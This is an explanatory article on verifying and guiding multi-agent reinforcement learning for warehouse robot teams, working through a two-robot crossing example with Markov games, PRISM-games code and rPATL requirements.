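# Verifying and guiding multi-agent reinforcement learning for robot teams with probabilistic temporal logic

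## What the method does and the ideas behind it

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several machines learn by trial and error how to act in a shared space. The approach suits warehouses, where mobile robots carry goods between storage and packing stations along the same aisles and crossings, and nobody can write in advance a good rule for every arrangement of robots and orders. But the robots can also learn bad rules. Liu and Li (2024), in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, name collisions, conflicts and congestion as the safety problems of such teams. They propose to model the team as a game that involves chance, check the game against written requirements, and repair it where it fails before training the robots under a safety limit, with the checked game as a guide.

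### What reward teaches and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the control program of one robot) observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Early in training, the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* that standard reinforcement learning gives the designer no way to state a safety constraint, so an optimal policy may be unsafe.

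Robots trained with a penalty for collisions may still risk them when doing so gives a higher expected return. For example, with invented numbers, a robot at the mouth of a one-lane aisle can enter at once or wait for the aisle to clear. If it enters at once, it gets through 95 times in 100 and receives a reward of 10; the other 5 times it meets a robot coming the other way and receives a penalty of 20. The expected return is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If it waits, it always gets through, but the delay reduces the reward by 2, so the return is 8. Successful training will therefore produce a robot that enters at once and collides, on average, once in twenty entries. A penalty above 30 would reverse the choice, but someone has to find that threshold, and it changes with the traffic, the delay and the value of a delivery. The robots also learn nothing from the penalty until some collisions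 have happened.

Adding robots makes this harder because each robot's surroundings include other robots whose policies are also changing, so what worked earlier in training may stop working. Riley and colleagues mostly use independent learners, which ignore joint actions and react to the other robots only through the changes those robots make to the environment. Conflict and congestion can then arise even when no single decision is bad. Two robots that each gain by entering first may both enter or, after enough penalties, both wait forever. Ten robots that each take the shortest route can meet in the same aisle. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, argue that multi-agent reinforcement learning cannot be used on its own where robots must not collide, because it lacks safety guarantees. They add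 that traditional control methods give rigorous guarantees for a handful of interacting robots, but that the constraints of different robots can conflict.

Researchers usually model a learning team as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. In each state, several players choose actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and those actions. A constrained Markov game adds costs to the rewards and limits the expected total of each cost. In the aisle, delivery and delay stay in the reward, but each collision now counts as a cost of 1, so the designer no longer has to decide how much a collision should count against a delivery. If the designer sets the limit at 0.01 per entry, the robot may rush at most one time in five. Rushing now earns 9.5 on average and waiting earns 8, so the highest expected reward within the limit is 8.3.

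*Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023) applies this form to robot teams. Each robot must maximise reward while meeting its own safety constraints and taking account of the other robots' constraints. However, the limit in the aisle still permits one collision per hundred entries, and an engineer may not call that safe. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues) uses a stricter definition of safety, zero constraint violation, where the usual formulation only brings the mean violation below a threshold.

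### Checking a model instead of testing the robots

A thousand simulated trips down the aisle without a collision would be encouraging, but a trained team with a true collision rate of 0.3% per trip would still achieve this about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trips also cover only the situations that the simulator happened to produce.

In model checking, an engineer writes a finite model of the system, with its states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each result, and writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic. A program then analyses all the behaviour that the model permits. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible results: confirmation that every execution meets the specification, or a counterexample, which is a trace that violates it. The paper contrasts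 this with falsification, which searches for a failing run and so can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. For probabilistic models, the checker can also compute a number, such as the highest collision probability over all the ways the robots might choose their actions.

Every such result is about the model, so the check can't account for a blind corner that the model leaves out. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025) describes a similar limit for learned policies, where the abstraction (the smaller model that stands in for the real system) depends on recorded data. According to the paper, a policy isn't proven safe when the checker finds no violation, because the abstraction may be poor and the recordings may miss whole regions. Its remedy is to keep searching for failures in high-risk and thinly recorded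 states. An exhaustive check and a test campaign therefore cover different gaps, and a careful team would want both.

### The three stages

Liu and Li's first stage produces a Markov game that represents the robot team, which they call a safety-constrained Markov game (SCMG). A Markov game needs players, states, actions, probabilities and rewards, so this stage requires knowledge of the warehouse: where the robots can be, what each can do there, what may result, and what counts as unsafe. They treat the SCMG as a runtime model, which is a model that engineers intend to keep consistent with a system as it operates.

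Liu and Li then check the SCMG against the safety constraints and functional requirements. They write the game in the input language of PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, and the requirements in rPATL, a logic for what a group of players can achieve and with what probability. If a requirement fails, they look for a counterexample, which they define as a sequence of states and actions that breaks it. They use the counterexample to refine the model, either by splitting a state or action into finer ones or by removing unsafe or unexpected states or actions, and then repeat the check.

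These repairs are all called "refinement", but they do different things. Splitting a state can make the model more accurate, as when "robot in the aisle" becomes "robot in the aisle, way clear" and "robot in the aisle, another approaching". Removing an action turns a description of what robots can do into a rule about what they may do, and the rule is useful only if the real robots obey it. The loop stops when all the requirements hold or when no further refinement is possible, and only the first of these leaves a verified model.

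The last stage, training, takes the verified SCMG and produces a policy for the robots using safety-constrained policy optimisation (SCPO). In outline, the robots gather experience and share observations, and each update raises a robot's return subject to the cost constraint, with a recovery step for a policy that has become infeasible. Liu and Li say the verified game "guides" this training, but its effect on safety depends on how it does so. A model can guide training by removing unsafe actions, which makes them impossible, by changing the reward, which only penalises them, or by supplying the number for the cost limit.

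### Two meanings of "runtime verification"

The title of Liu and Li's paper may lead a reader to expect a monitor in the usual sense, which is software that checks the robots as they work and intervenes when something goes wrong. In the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, run-time monitoring means checking continuously, during execution, whether a policy is running into an error, so that the system can halt and a person can intervene. Some monitors also forecast upcoming behaviour and raise the alarm before a violation. Monitoring developed as a lightweight alternative to full model checking, partly because the number of states in a model increases very rapidly as systems grow, but it gives weaker guarantees. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, likewise lists model checking and runtime verification as separate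 research areas.

Liu and Li use "runtime verification" for the second stage of their method, in which they repeatedly check and refine the runtime model. In their abstract, they claim that this stage "guarantees the safety of robots' behaviors before training". There is no trained policy to monitor at that point, so their runtime verification is model checking, and "runtime" describes the kind of model.

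A check before training and a monitor cannot replace each other, which matters to anyone who has to approve a deployment. The check can rule out bad plans long before a robot moves, but it cannot account for events missing from the model. A monitor can catch a slipping wheel or a box that has fallen into the aisle, even if the modeller did not think of it, provided that the sensors detect it and the requirement covers it.

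### Where the parts come from

Temporal logic entered computing in 1977, when Amir Pnueli proposed using it to specify programs that keep running and reacting. The early logics could express whether all runs of a system satisfy a property, or whether some run does. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents ATL, a logic first introduced in 1997 that can also express whether a component can make choices that guarantee the property no matter what the others do. ATL treats the components as players and has an operator for the runs that a chosen set of players can force. This operator means "some run" if the set contains all the players and "all runs" if the set is empty.

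They illustrate the difference with a processor that must be able to reach a memory cell. The older logic CTL can express that the processor gets access if all the processors cooperate, while ATL can express the much stronger guarantee that it gets access whatever the others do. A warehouse robot working among forklifts and people often needs the stronger guarantee.

PATL extends ATL with probabilities, and Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, added expected rewards and costs to get rPATL. In their example, rPATL is used to ask whether two nodes of a network can together end a protocol within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever two other nodes do. Chen and colleagues also built the checker by extending an existing tool, PRISM, and in a study of energy management they found that users had a strong incentive to deviate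 from the intended algorithm. Their games are turn-based, with one player moving in each state. Robots that move simultaneously need concurrent games, and Liu and Li cite a later version of PRISM-games, from 2020, that also supports these.

The learning side builds most directly on assured reinforcement learning. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) modelled a single agent's problem as an abstract Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with only one decision-maker. They used probabilistic model checking to find abstract policies that met the constraints, then restricted the agent's exploration to what those policies allowed. Riley and colleagues applied the idea to two robots patrolling a nuclear plant. Every room needs three visits, and one room has enough radiation to damage a robot that stays too long.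 The requirements include completing the visits with a probability of at least 0.8 and keeping the accumulated risk of damage within a bound of 0.20. Like Liu and Li, Riley and colleagues build an abstract model, verify it and then learn within it. They also specify how the model guides the learning, which is that the verified policy constrains the robots' behaviour. On the modelling side, Liu and Li replaced the decision process with a game, and the logic without coalitions with rPATL.

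SCPO belongs to another line of work, constrained policy optimisation, which began with single agents. Gu and colleagues extended this kind of training to robot teams. They claim that, under their theoretical algorithm, the reward never falls and the safety constraints hold at every iteration. This claim concerns costs during training and doesn't require a model checker. Liu and Li combine the two lines of work because they expect them to work better together.

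In their 2026 survey, Manganaris and colleagues call the combination of temporal-logic constraints with ordinary reward a critical direction, because many specifications have trivial solutions when used alone. For example, a robot told only to keep returning to its charger can obey by never leaving it. They are more doubtful about discrete abstractions, the kind of model that Liu and Li check. These models support rich requirements and strong guarantees, but they grow rapidly in size, and the survey's authors judge it unrealistic in most cases to assume that they are faithful to the environment. They see research moving towards numerical methods that scale better. They also find formal methods for multi-agent policies far less explored than those for single agents. In their assessment, even the approaches that split a team into parts and verify each under stated assumptions about the others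 have not yet reached the scale that practical deployment needs.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The one-lane aisle from earlier now has a robot at each end. At each step, each robot can enter or wait. If both enter, they collide, and if both wait, neither moves.

This model has a safe strategy in which the left robot enters first and the right robot waits until the aisle is clear. A model checker would report that the two together can complete both trips with collision probability 0. This means that a suitable joint strategy exists, which is the natural reading of an rPATL formula about what a coalition can achieve. One of the requirements that Liu and Li report is of this type, the highest probability with which players 1 and 2 can reach their target, computed as 1.0. If the game has no third player, the coalition has no opponent, and the question is only whether some joint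 strategy works. A decision process of the kind that Riley and colleagues used could also answer that.

The existence of a safe strategy does not mean that every behaviour the model allows is safe. In this example, both robots are allowed to enter at once. An engineer can make every allowed behaviour safe by forbidding the right robot to enter while the left one is waiting or inside. This result is more useful for learning, because a learner explores and will not follow a safe strategy merely because one exists. If all its remaining options are safe, it can try them all. Liu and Li have a similar requirement, which uses the lowest probability over the players' choices and again has the value 1.0. However, it measures whether the team eventually reaches a state labelled "safe", which can happen after a collision.

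Even if all the behaviour allowed in the model is safe, the trained robots may not be. They have to stay within what the model allows, and the model has to include whatever can harm them. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold where the abstract model fails to capture the problem. A robot's limited view may also prevent it from following a strategy. A strategy, as Chen and colleagues define it, may depend on the entire history of the game, while a robot behind a shelf sees only a few metres of aisle. The right-hand robot in the example can obey the rule only if it knows that the left-hand one is there.

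Given these distinctions, Liu and Li's guarantee of safety "before training" can apply only to behaviour in the SCMG. How much of it holds on the warehouse floor depends on how accurate the model is, how strictly it constrains training, and how the robots behave when tested.

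## Building a game model of the robot team

Much of what a check can reveal depends on which situations, actions and accidents the engineer includes in the model. The example from here on is a small crossing.

Two robots stand on opposite sides of a crossing that has room for only one of them. At each step, each robot chooses to go or to wait without knowing the other's choice. If both go, they collide with probability 0.2, which ends the run; otherwise both get through. If only one goes, it crosses safely and the other can cross afterwards. If both wait, nothing changes.

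| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| go | go | collision with probability 0.2, both across with probability 0.8 |
| go | wait | robot 1 is across, robot 2 is still at the crossing |
| wait | go | robot 2 is across, robot 1 is still at the crossing |
| wait | wait | no change |

This gives five states: both robots at the crossing, only robot 1 across, only robot 2 across, both across, and collision.

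### Concurrent and turn-based games

Shapley introduced stochastic games in the 1950s, according to David Parker, one of the developers of PRISM-games. The crossing is a concurrent game because the robots choose their actions at the same time. *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* defines such a game as a tuple (N, S, s̄, A, Δ, δ, AP, L). The components for the crossing are as follows.

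- N is the set of players, here robots 1 and 2.
- S is a finite set of states, here the five above, and s̄ is the state in which the game starts.
- A is the set of joint actions. A joint action has one entry for each player, such as (go, wait), and an entry can also be a special idle action.
- Δ gives the actions available in each state. A robot that has already crossed can't go again. A player with no available action idles.
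- δ takes a state and a joint action and returns a probability for each possible next state. The table above is δ for the starting state.
- AP is a set of names, such as "collision", and L attaches them to states. Requirements use these names to pick out states.

Rewards and costs come on top of the tuple, as numbers attached to states or to joint actions.

The turn-based game of Chen and colleagues is the tuple ⟨Π, S, A, (Sᵢ), Δ, AP, χ⟩. Π is the set of players, S and AP are as before, and χ attaches the names. The set A now contains single actions, because only one player moves at a time. Each state belongs to exactly one player, and Sᵢ is the set of states that belong to player i. Δ is now the transition function, which takes a state and one action. It is undefined for unavailable actions, but every state must have at least one available action. A turn-based game is thus a concurrent game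 in which all players but one idle in every state.

To write the crossing this way, the engineer has to decide which robot moves first. If robot 1 does, its choice leads to an extra state that records either "robot 1 has chosen to go" or "robot 1 has chosen to wait", and robot 2 chooses in that state. This means robot 2's strategy can depend on what robot 1 has just chosen.

### What it is worth to move second

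PRISM's *Futures market investor* is an example of how much this can matter. Under its rules, an investor can reserve a fixed number of shares on the first day of any month, receives them a month later, and sells them at that day's price. The market plays against the investor and can bar a reservation. In the turn-based code, the investor decides first, then the market decides whether to bar the reservation, and then the share value changes.

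Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that a single investor gains nothing when the investor and the market choose simultaneously instead of in turn. The market has the same information as the investor, so it can work out when investing is best without seeing the investor's decision.

They then added a second investor, with both investors earning less if they cash in during the same month. In the turn-based version, the investors decide one after the other, and then the market decides. *PRISM-games 3.0* calls the market's resulting advantage unfair and the investors' joint profit in that model artificially low. When all three choose at once, the market may know that it is a good month for one investor to reserve but not which one will, so it may bar the wrong one.

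The earlier study also reports the expected profit of one investor playing alone against everybody else over three months. In the turn-based game, the investor does best by reserving in the first month, when the market cannot bar it, for an expected profit of 3.75. In the concurrent game, it reserves in the first month with a probability of about 0.49 and otherwise mostly in the second, and expects about 4.33, roughly 15% more from the same market. It gains because the other investor can no longer make sure of investing in the same month.

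The turn-based model in that example was too pessimistic, which an engineer concerned with safety might accept, but turn-based models can also be too optimistic. Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled a user who requests services from three providers, which warn one another about unpaid bills. A turn-based model completes each request before the next one starts. In the concurrent model, the user can make several requests at once and obtain more unpaid services before the warnings arrive, so a turn-based check would have understated the loss.

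The crossing shows both errors. Suppose the team doesn't control robot 2, and the engineer assumes it will try to stop robot 1 from crossing safely. If robot 2 moves second, it can go whenever robot 1 goes and wait whenever robot 1 waits, which limits robot 1's chance of ever crossing safely to 0.8. If robot 1 moves second, it can avoid every collision by doing the opposite of robot 2, but a real robot can't do that if it learns of the other's choice too late. A turn-based model is right when the robots do take turns, for example because a traffic controller releases them one at a time.

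### The constrained Markov game

Training needs a somewhat different tuple. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) defines a constrained Markov game as ⟨N, S, A, p, ρ⁰, γ, R, C, c⟩. N, S and A are again the agents, states and joint actions, and p gives the transition probabilities. A distribution ρ⁰ over starting states replaces the single starting state. R is the reward shared by the whole team. Each agent can have several cost functions. C contains these functions, and c contains a limit for each. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards and costs count for less.

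A joint policy π is feasible if it keeps every cost within its limit. For cost j of agent i, this means

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⱼⁱ(sₜ, aₜⁱ) ] ≤ cⱼⁱ,

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜⁱ is the agent's own action, and E is the average over all the runs that π can produce.

Discounting makes later collisions count less. If each collision counts as 1 before discounting and γ is 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 to the sum. A limit of 0.01 on this sum is therefore not the same as a 1% limit on the probability of a collision, and an engineer has to convert a number from a checked requirement before using it as c. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) applies its constraints to each state separately, whereas this limit applies only to the sum.

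The cost in this definition also depends only on the state and the agent's own action. That isn't enough at the crossing, where "robot 1 goes" is harmless or dangerous depending on what robot 2 does. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of two cars that enter an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. In their formulation, one agent's action affects another's costs through the states that follow, so the engineer would have to assign the cost of a collision one step later, in the collision state. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) lets costs depend on joint actions, so the engineer can assign a cost directly to (go, go).

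In Gu and colleagues' game, each agent draws its action independently of the others, but a checker analysing a coalition treats its members as one player who picks a joint action. That player can toss a single coin to decide which of two robots goes. If each robot tosses its own coin instead, both will go a quarter of the time. A coalition strategy may therefore rely on coordination that the trained robots don't have, unless the engineer gives them a fixed priority or a way to communicate.

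Liu and Li's SCMG has to serve both model checking and training. The checked game needs two players, states labelled "reach_target" and "safe", and a reward that accumulates over the run, because the requirements they check refer to all of these. Their training algorithm uses an expected cost and a limit on it, as in a constrained Markov game. It also allows for robots that observe only part of the state, but neither tuple for model checking includes partial observation. Anyone who rebuilds the method has to keep the two uses consistent, above all by ensuring that "safe" in the checked game and the cost in training refer to the same events.

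### The crossing in PRISM-games

A few lines of the PRISM-games language are enough to model the crossing. The model below follows an example in PRISM's *Modelling Language*, in which two users share a radio channel and can interfere with each other's messages.

```
csg

player p1 robot1 endplayer
player p2 robot2 endplayer

const double pc;  // probability of a collision if both go

module crossing
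  crash : bool init false;
  [go1,go2]   true -> pc:(crash'=true) + (1-pc):(crash'=false);
  [go1,wait2] true -> (crash'=false);
  [wait1,go2] true -> (crash'=false);
endmodule

module robot1
  x1 : [0..1] init 0;  // 0 = at the crossing, 1 = across
  [go1]   x1=0 & !crash -> (x1'=crash'?0:1);
  [wait1] true -> true;
endmodule

module robot2 = robot1 [ x1=x2, go1=go2, wait1=wait2 ] endmodule

label "collision" = crash;
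label "done" = x1=1 & x2=1;

rewards "collisions"
  [go1,go2] true : pc;
endrewards
```

The keyword `csg` declares a concurrent stochastic game (a turn-based one starts with `smg`). The two `player` lines give each robot control of one module, a part of the model with its own variables and commands. The constant `pc` has no value until the engineer supplies one, such as 0.2, when running the check.

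A command consists of an action name in square brackets, a condition, an arrow and an update. Robot 1 can perform `go1` if it is still at the crossing (`x1=0`) and there has been no collision. A prime marks the value of a variable after the step, so `x1'=crash'?0:1` means the robot stays where it is if this step produces a collision and crosses otherwise. `wait1` is always possible and changes nothing. After a collision it is the only action left, so the game stays in that state.

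The module `crossing` belongs to neither player and models the random outcomes. Its first command applies when both robots go, and the other two apply when only one does. PRISM does not allow open choices in a module without a player, and `crossing` has none because each pair of actions matches at most one command. Players also cannot share action names, so the robots use `go1` and `go2`. The line for `robot2` copies the first robot's module under new names.

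An earlier implementation for concurrent games required each player's updates to be independent of the other players' choices. Version 3.0 dropped this rule. The rule would have prevented a direct description of the crossing, because the result of going depends on the other robot's choice.

The reward structure at the end counts expected collisions. It adds `pc` whenever both robots go, since each such attempt causes 0.2 collisions on average. Adding 1 in the collision state instead would make the total infinite, because the game never leaves that state and the 1 would be added again at every step.

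### Choosing states, actions and players

The crossing example came with its rules, but for a real warehouse the engineer has to define them, starting with what a state records. A state has to contain everything that changes what can happen next or how likely it is. This nearly always includes position. It also includes load, battery charge and floor condition if they affect braking, but each of those three multiplies the number of states, so it is always tempting to leave them out.

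Each action in the model also combines many smaller ones. "Go" covers several seconds of accelerating, steering and braking by the robot's driving software, so the 0.2 depends on that software as much as on the crossing. If a software update or further training changes how the robots brake, the engineer has to measure the 0.2 again.

The players are the parties whose choices the engineer leaves open. A wheel slipping on a wet floor involves no choice, so it belongs in the transition probabilities. A person walking through the warehouse can be modeled as a player or with probabilities. If the person is a player outside the coalition, the analysis assumes they will do whatever is worst for the robots among the actions the model allows. A guarantee under this assumption is strong, but there may be no strategy that achieves it, since a person who may step in front of a moving robot at any time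 can always cause a collision. If the person's behavior is modeled with probabilities, the engineer needs to know how often people step in front of robots, and the result holds only while that rate stays the same.

The number of players need not match the number of machines or people. The model with two investors has five players because it adds one to decide on barring, one to control the share values and one to update the month. In the study of unpaid services, the single user is modelled as four players, one for dealing with each of the three providers and one for buying directly, so that the user can do several things at once. A robot that drives and operates a gripper at the same time could need more than one player for the same reason.

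### Which states count as unsafe

A bad label can ruin an otherwise good model, even though labels look like its simplest part. In PRISM's *Robot Coordination*, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid and must swap places. They can move diagonally, and a move may slip into a neighbouring direction. The label "crash" applies when both robots are in the same square after a step.

On a grid with an odd number of squares per side, two robots that follow the diagonal will probably meet in the middle square. A grid with an even number has no middle square, so the robots swap places in a single step. PRISM describes this as jumping over each other, and the model doesn't count it as a crash. When time is short, the optimal strategy on an even grid therefore sends both robots straight down the diagonal. This is harmless in a case study meant to demonstrate the tool, but on a warehouse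 floor the robots would collide head-on. The computation is correct, but the crash label omits swaps, and swapping is the best way to reach the goal. A model for real robots has to compare their paths during each step as well as their positions after it.

The crossing example avoids this problem by recording the collision as an event in its own variable. An engineer still has to decide what counts as unsafe. If they count any step in which both robots enter, whether or not the robots touch, the probability of an unsafe event when both go is 1 instead of 0.2.

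Modelling the effects of a crash requires similar care. The grid model assigns one unit of time to an ordinary move and ten to a move after a crash, so the robots recover after a delay, whereas in the crossing model a crash is final. Treating a crash as a delay may be justified if it breaks a pallet, but not if it injures a person. If crashes are only delays, a strategy that minimises expected time will allow some of them.

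### Where the probabilities come from

The 0.2 in the crossing has to come from somewhere. Suppose the engineer sends both robots into the crossing together 100 times and counts 20 collisions. The estimate is 20/100 = 0.2, but 100 trials don't settle the number. A common way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% interval, from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. With p̂ for the estimate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96, its ends are

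( p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

which comes to about 0.13 and 0.29. With 200 collisions in 1,000 trials, the interval would narrow to about 0.18 to 0.23. Ten times the work makes it roughly three times narrower.

A checker given 0.2 will treat it as exact. If two robots entering together were allowed to collide with a probability of at most 0.25, the model would pass at 0.2 and fail at 0.29. The code leaves `pc` open so that the engineer can repeat the check at both ends of the interval. With dozens of estimated probabilities, trying all the combinations becomes impractical. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the uncertainty into the game by letting transition probabilities vary adversarially while the cost limits still apply.

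The zero probabilities in a model deserve more suspicion than the 0.2, because no check of the model will find an accident that the engineer has ruled out with a zero. Under the rules of the crossing, for example, a robot that goes alone never collides, but a hundred solo crossings without an accident would not prove that.

The trials also have to match the state they describe. Suppose that in 50 of the 100 trials the robots carried heavy loads and collided 18 times, and in the other 50 they carried nothing and collided twice. The average is still 0.2, but the risk is 0.36 for loaded robots and 0.04 for empty ones. A model that doesn't record the load will be wrong about both, and more trials of the same mixture will only narrow the interval around 0.2.

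### Sensor error and delay

In the crossing model, each robot always knows whether the other has crossed. The check therefore gives the plan "robot 1 goes first, robot 2 waits until it is across" a collision probability of exactly 0, however poor the real sensors are. Suppose robot 2's sensor wrongly reports a clear crossing 2 times in 100, and robot 2 then drives in alongside robot 1 with the usual collision risk of 0.2. The collision probability is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or one collision in 250 crossings. A warehouse with 1,000 such crossings a day would have about four collisions a day.

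If errors are independent from one step to the next, the engineer can add this risk to the line for `[go1,wait2]` as a 0.004 probability that `crash` becomes true. A dirty lens causes errors at successive steps, so the model needs a separate variable for it. Even then, the robot may not be able to observe every variable that the computed strategy uses. Kwiatkowska and colleagues listed strategies with partial observation as possible future work when they introduced their method for concurrent games.

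The crossing model also leaves out delay. A choice and its result take one step, and both robots know the new state as soon as the step ends. A real robot may act on a message that is half a second old, sent before the other robot moved. The model gives the same result whether the robots exchange positions every ten milliseconds or every two seconds. PRISM-games 3.0 supports clocks only in turn-based games, so an engineer who wants both simultaneous choices and timing has to count time in steps.

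Other tools focus on timing. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) describes a timed model of a robot team and equivalent simulation code for ROS2, a widely used software platform for robots. The paper uses model checking to look for collisions and deadlock, to check whether the robots reach their goals, and to find operating parameters that keep the team safe. For the crossing, one such parameter would be how old a position report can be before robot 2 has to ignore it and wait.

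## Writing the requirements in temporal logic

The crossing model has labels for a collision and for both robots having crossed, but no requirement about either. To turn "the robots must not collide" into an rPATL formula, the engineer has to decide what probability of collision is acceptable, over how many steps, and whether one robot has to prevent the collision alone or can count on the other to cooperate.

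### The grammar of rPATL

Chen and colleagues build rPATL from two kinds of formula. State formulas (φ) are true or false in a state of the game, and path formulas (ψ) are true or false of a path, which is one infinite run of the game.

```
φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P⋈q [ψ] | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Rʳ⋈x [F⋆ φ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ
```

Here a is a label such as "collision", C is a coalition, and ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >. The number q is a probability, x is an amount of reward and k is a number of steps. The letter r names a reward structure, and ⋆ marks one of three reward types. The path operators have these meanings:

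- X φ ("next"): φ holds after one step.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds in every state before that point.
- φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("bounded until"): the same, with φ₂ holding after at most k steps.
- F φ ("eventually"): an abbreviation of true U φ. F≤k is the bounded version.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds in every state of the path, so ¬φ never does.

The grammar has no direct way to write "always", so Chen and colleagues derive it by turning the probability bound around. A probability of at least q that φ always holds is the same as a probability of at most 1 − q that φ eventually fails. "Never collide, with probability at least 0.99" therefore becomes

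`<<p1,p2>> P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]`

in the notation of PRISM-games.

An unbounded "eventually" covers the whole infinite run. This is fine at the crossing, where each robot crosses once. If the robots kept coming back with new orders, the 0.004 risk from the faulty sensor would grow to 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98 after 1,000 crossings and then approach 1. No team that keeps working could meet the 0.01 bound, so the engineer would need F≤k, with k covering a shift or a day.

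### Who has to ensure it

To evaluate a coalition formula, Chen and colleagues convert the game into a two-player game. Player 1 makes the coalition's choices, and player 2 makes everyone else's. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] holds in a state if player 1 has a single strategy σ₁ that keeps the probability of ψ at or above q against every strategy σ₂ of player 2, including the most harmful one.

Replacing the bound with "=?" gives a number instead of true or false:

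⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=?[ψ] = sup over σ₁ of inf over σ₂ of Pr(ψ)

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmin=?[ψ] = inf over σ₁ of sup over σ₂ of Pr(ψ)

The sup and inf are the highest and lowest values that strategies can reach or approach. "Max" and "min" describe the coalition's goal, and its opponents always have the opposite goal. These labels are easy to mix up. For example, a comment in PRISM's guide to properties describes a Pmin query as a maximum.

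At the crossing, suppose robot 1 tries to get across within k steps and robot 2 tries to stop it. The query is `<<p1>> Pmax=? [ F<=k x1=1 ]`, and the answer is 1 − 0.2/k. Robot 1 achieves this by picking one of the k steps at random and going then, or as soon as robot 2 is across. Even if robot 2 knows this plan, it doesn't know which step robot 1 has picked. It guesses right with probability 1/k, and the robots then collide with probability 0.2. Robot 1 can guarantee a success probability of 0.8 with one step, 0.98 with ten and 0.99 with twenty.

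Without a step limit, robot 1 can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes by spreading its choice over more steps. The probability can't be exactly 1, because robot 1 has to go at some step with positive probability, and robot 2 may go at the same step. So `<<p1>> Pmax=? [ F x1=1 ]` has the value 1, while `<<p1>> P>=1 [ F x1=1 ]` is false. In a concurrent game with an opponent, a probability bound of 0.999 is usually a better requirement than a bound of 1.

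### The crossing requirements as formulas

| Formula | In English | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| `<<p1,p2>> P>=1 [ F "done" ]` | Together, the robots can make sure that both get across. | True: one goes first. |
| `<<p1,p2>> P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]` | Together, they can keep the probability of ever colliding to 1% or less. | True: one goes first, or neither goes. |
| `<<p1>> P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]` | Robot 1 can do this alone, whatever robot 2 does. | True: robot 1 never goes. |
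| `<<p1>> P>=0.95 [ F<=5 x1=1 ]` | Robot 1 can be across within five steps with probability at least 0.95, whatever robot 2 does. | True: the value is 0.96. |
| `<<p1,p2>> P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U "done" ]` | Together, they can get across without colliding first, with probability at least 0.99. | True: one goes first. |
| `<<>> P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]` | However both robots behave, the probability of a collision is 1% or less. | False: both may go, and the value is 0.2. |

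Robot 1 satisfies the third formula by standing still forever, which is why a safety formula needs a progress formula beside it.

The last formula has an empty coalition, so no player is assumed to be trying to keep the robots safe, and the bound has to hold for every strategy of every player. This formula matters most for robots that will explore during training. It becomes true if robot 2 is not allowed to go until robot 1 is across.

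Chen and colleagues also allow a question mark in place of the coalition. Each player then has a price, and the formula is true if some coalition whose total price is within a given budget can meet the bound. If each robot has a price of 1, a budget of 1 is enough to prevent collisions at the crossing. Getting both robots across requires a budget of 2, because a robot outside the coalition may not move.

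### Three ways to count a reward

The reward operator R works like P, but instead of a probability it bounds the expected total reward accumulated until a path reaches a target. Chen and colleagues define three reward types, which differ in how they treat paths that never reach the target.

Suppose each attempt to go uses 5 units of energy and the target is "done". If both robots go at once, they use 10 units. They get across four times in five, and otherwise they collide and never reach the target.

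| Type | Reward if the path misses the target | Both go at once | Both wait forever | A use for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F∞ | infinite | ∞ | ∞ | delivery time |
| Fc | the total accumulated | 10 | 0 | energy or wear, including on failed trips |
| F0 | zero | 8 | 0 | a bonus that counts only if the job is finished |

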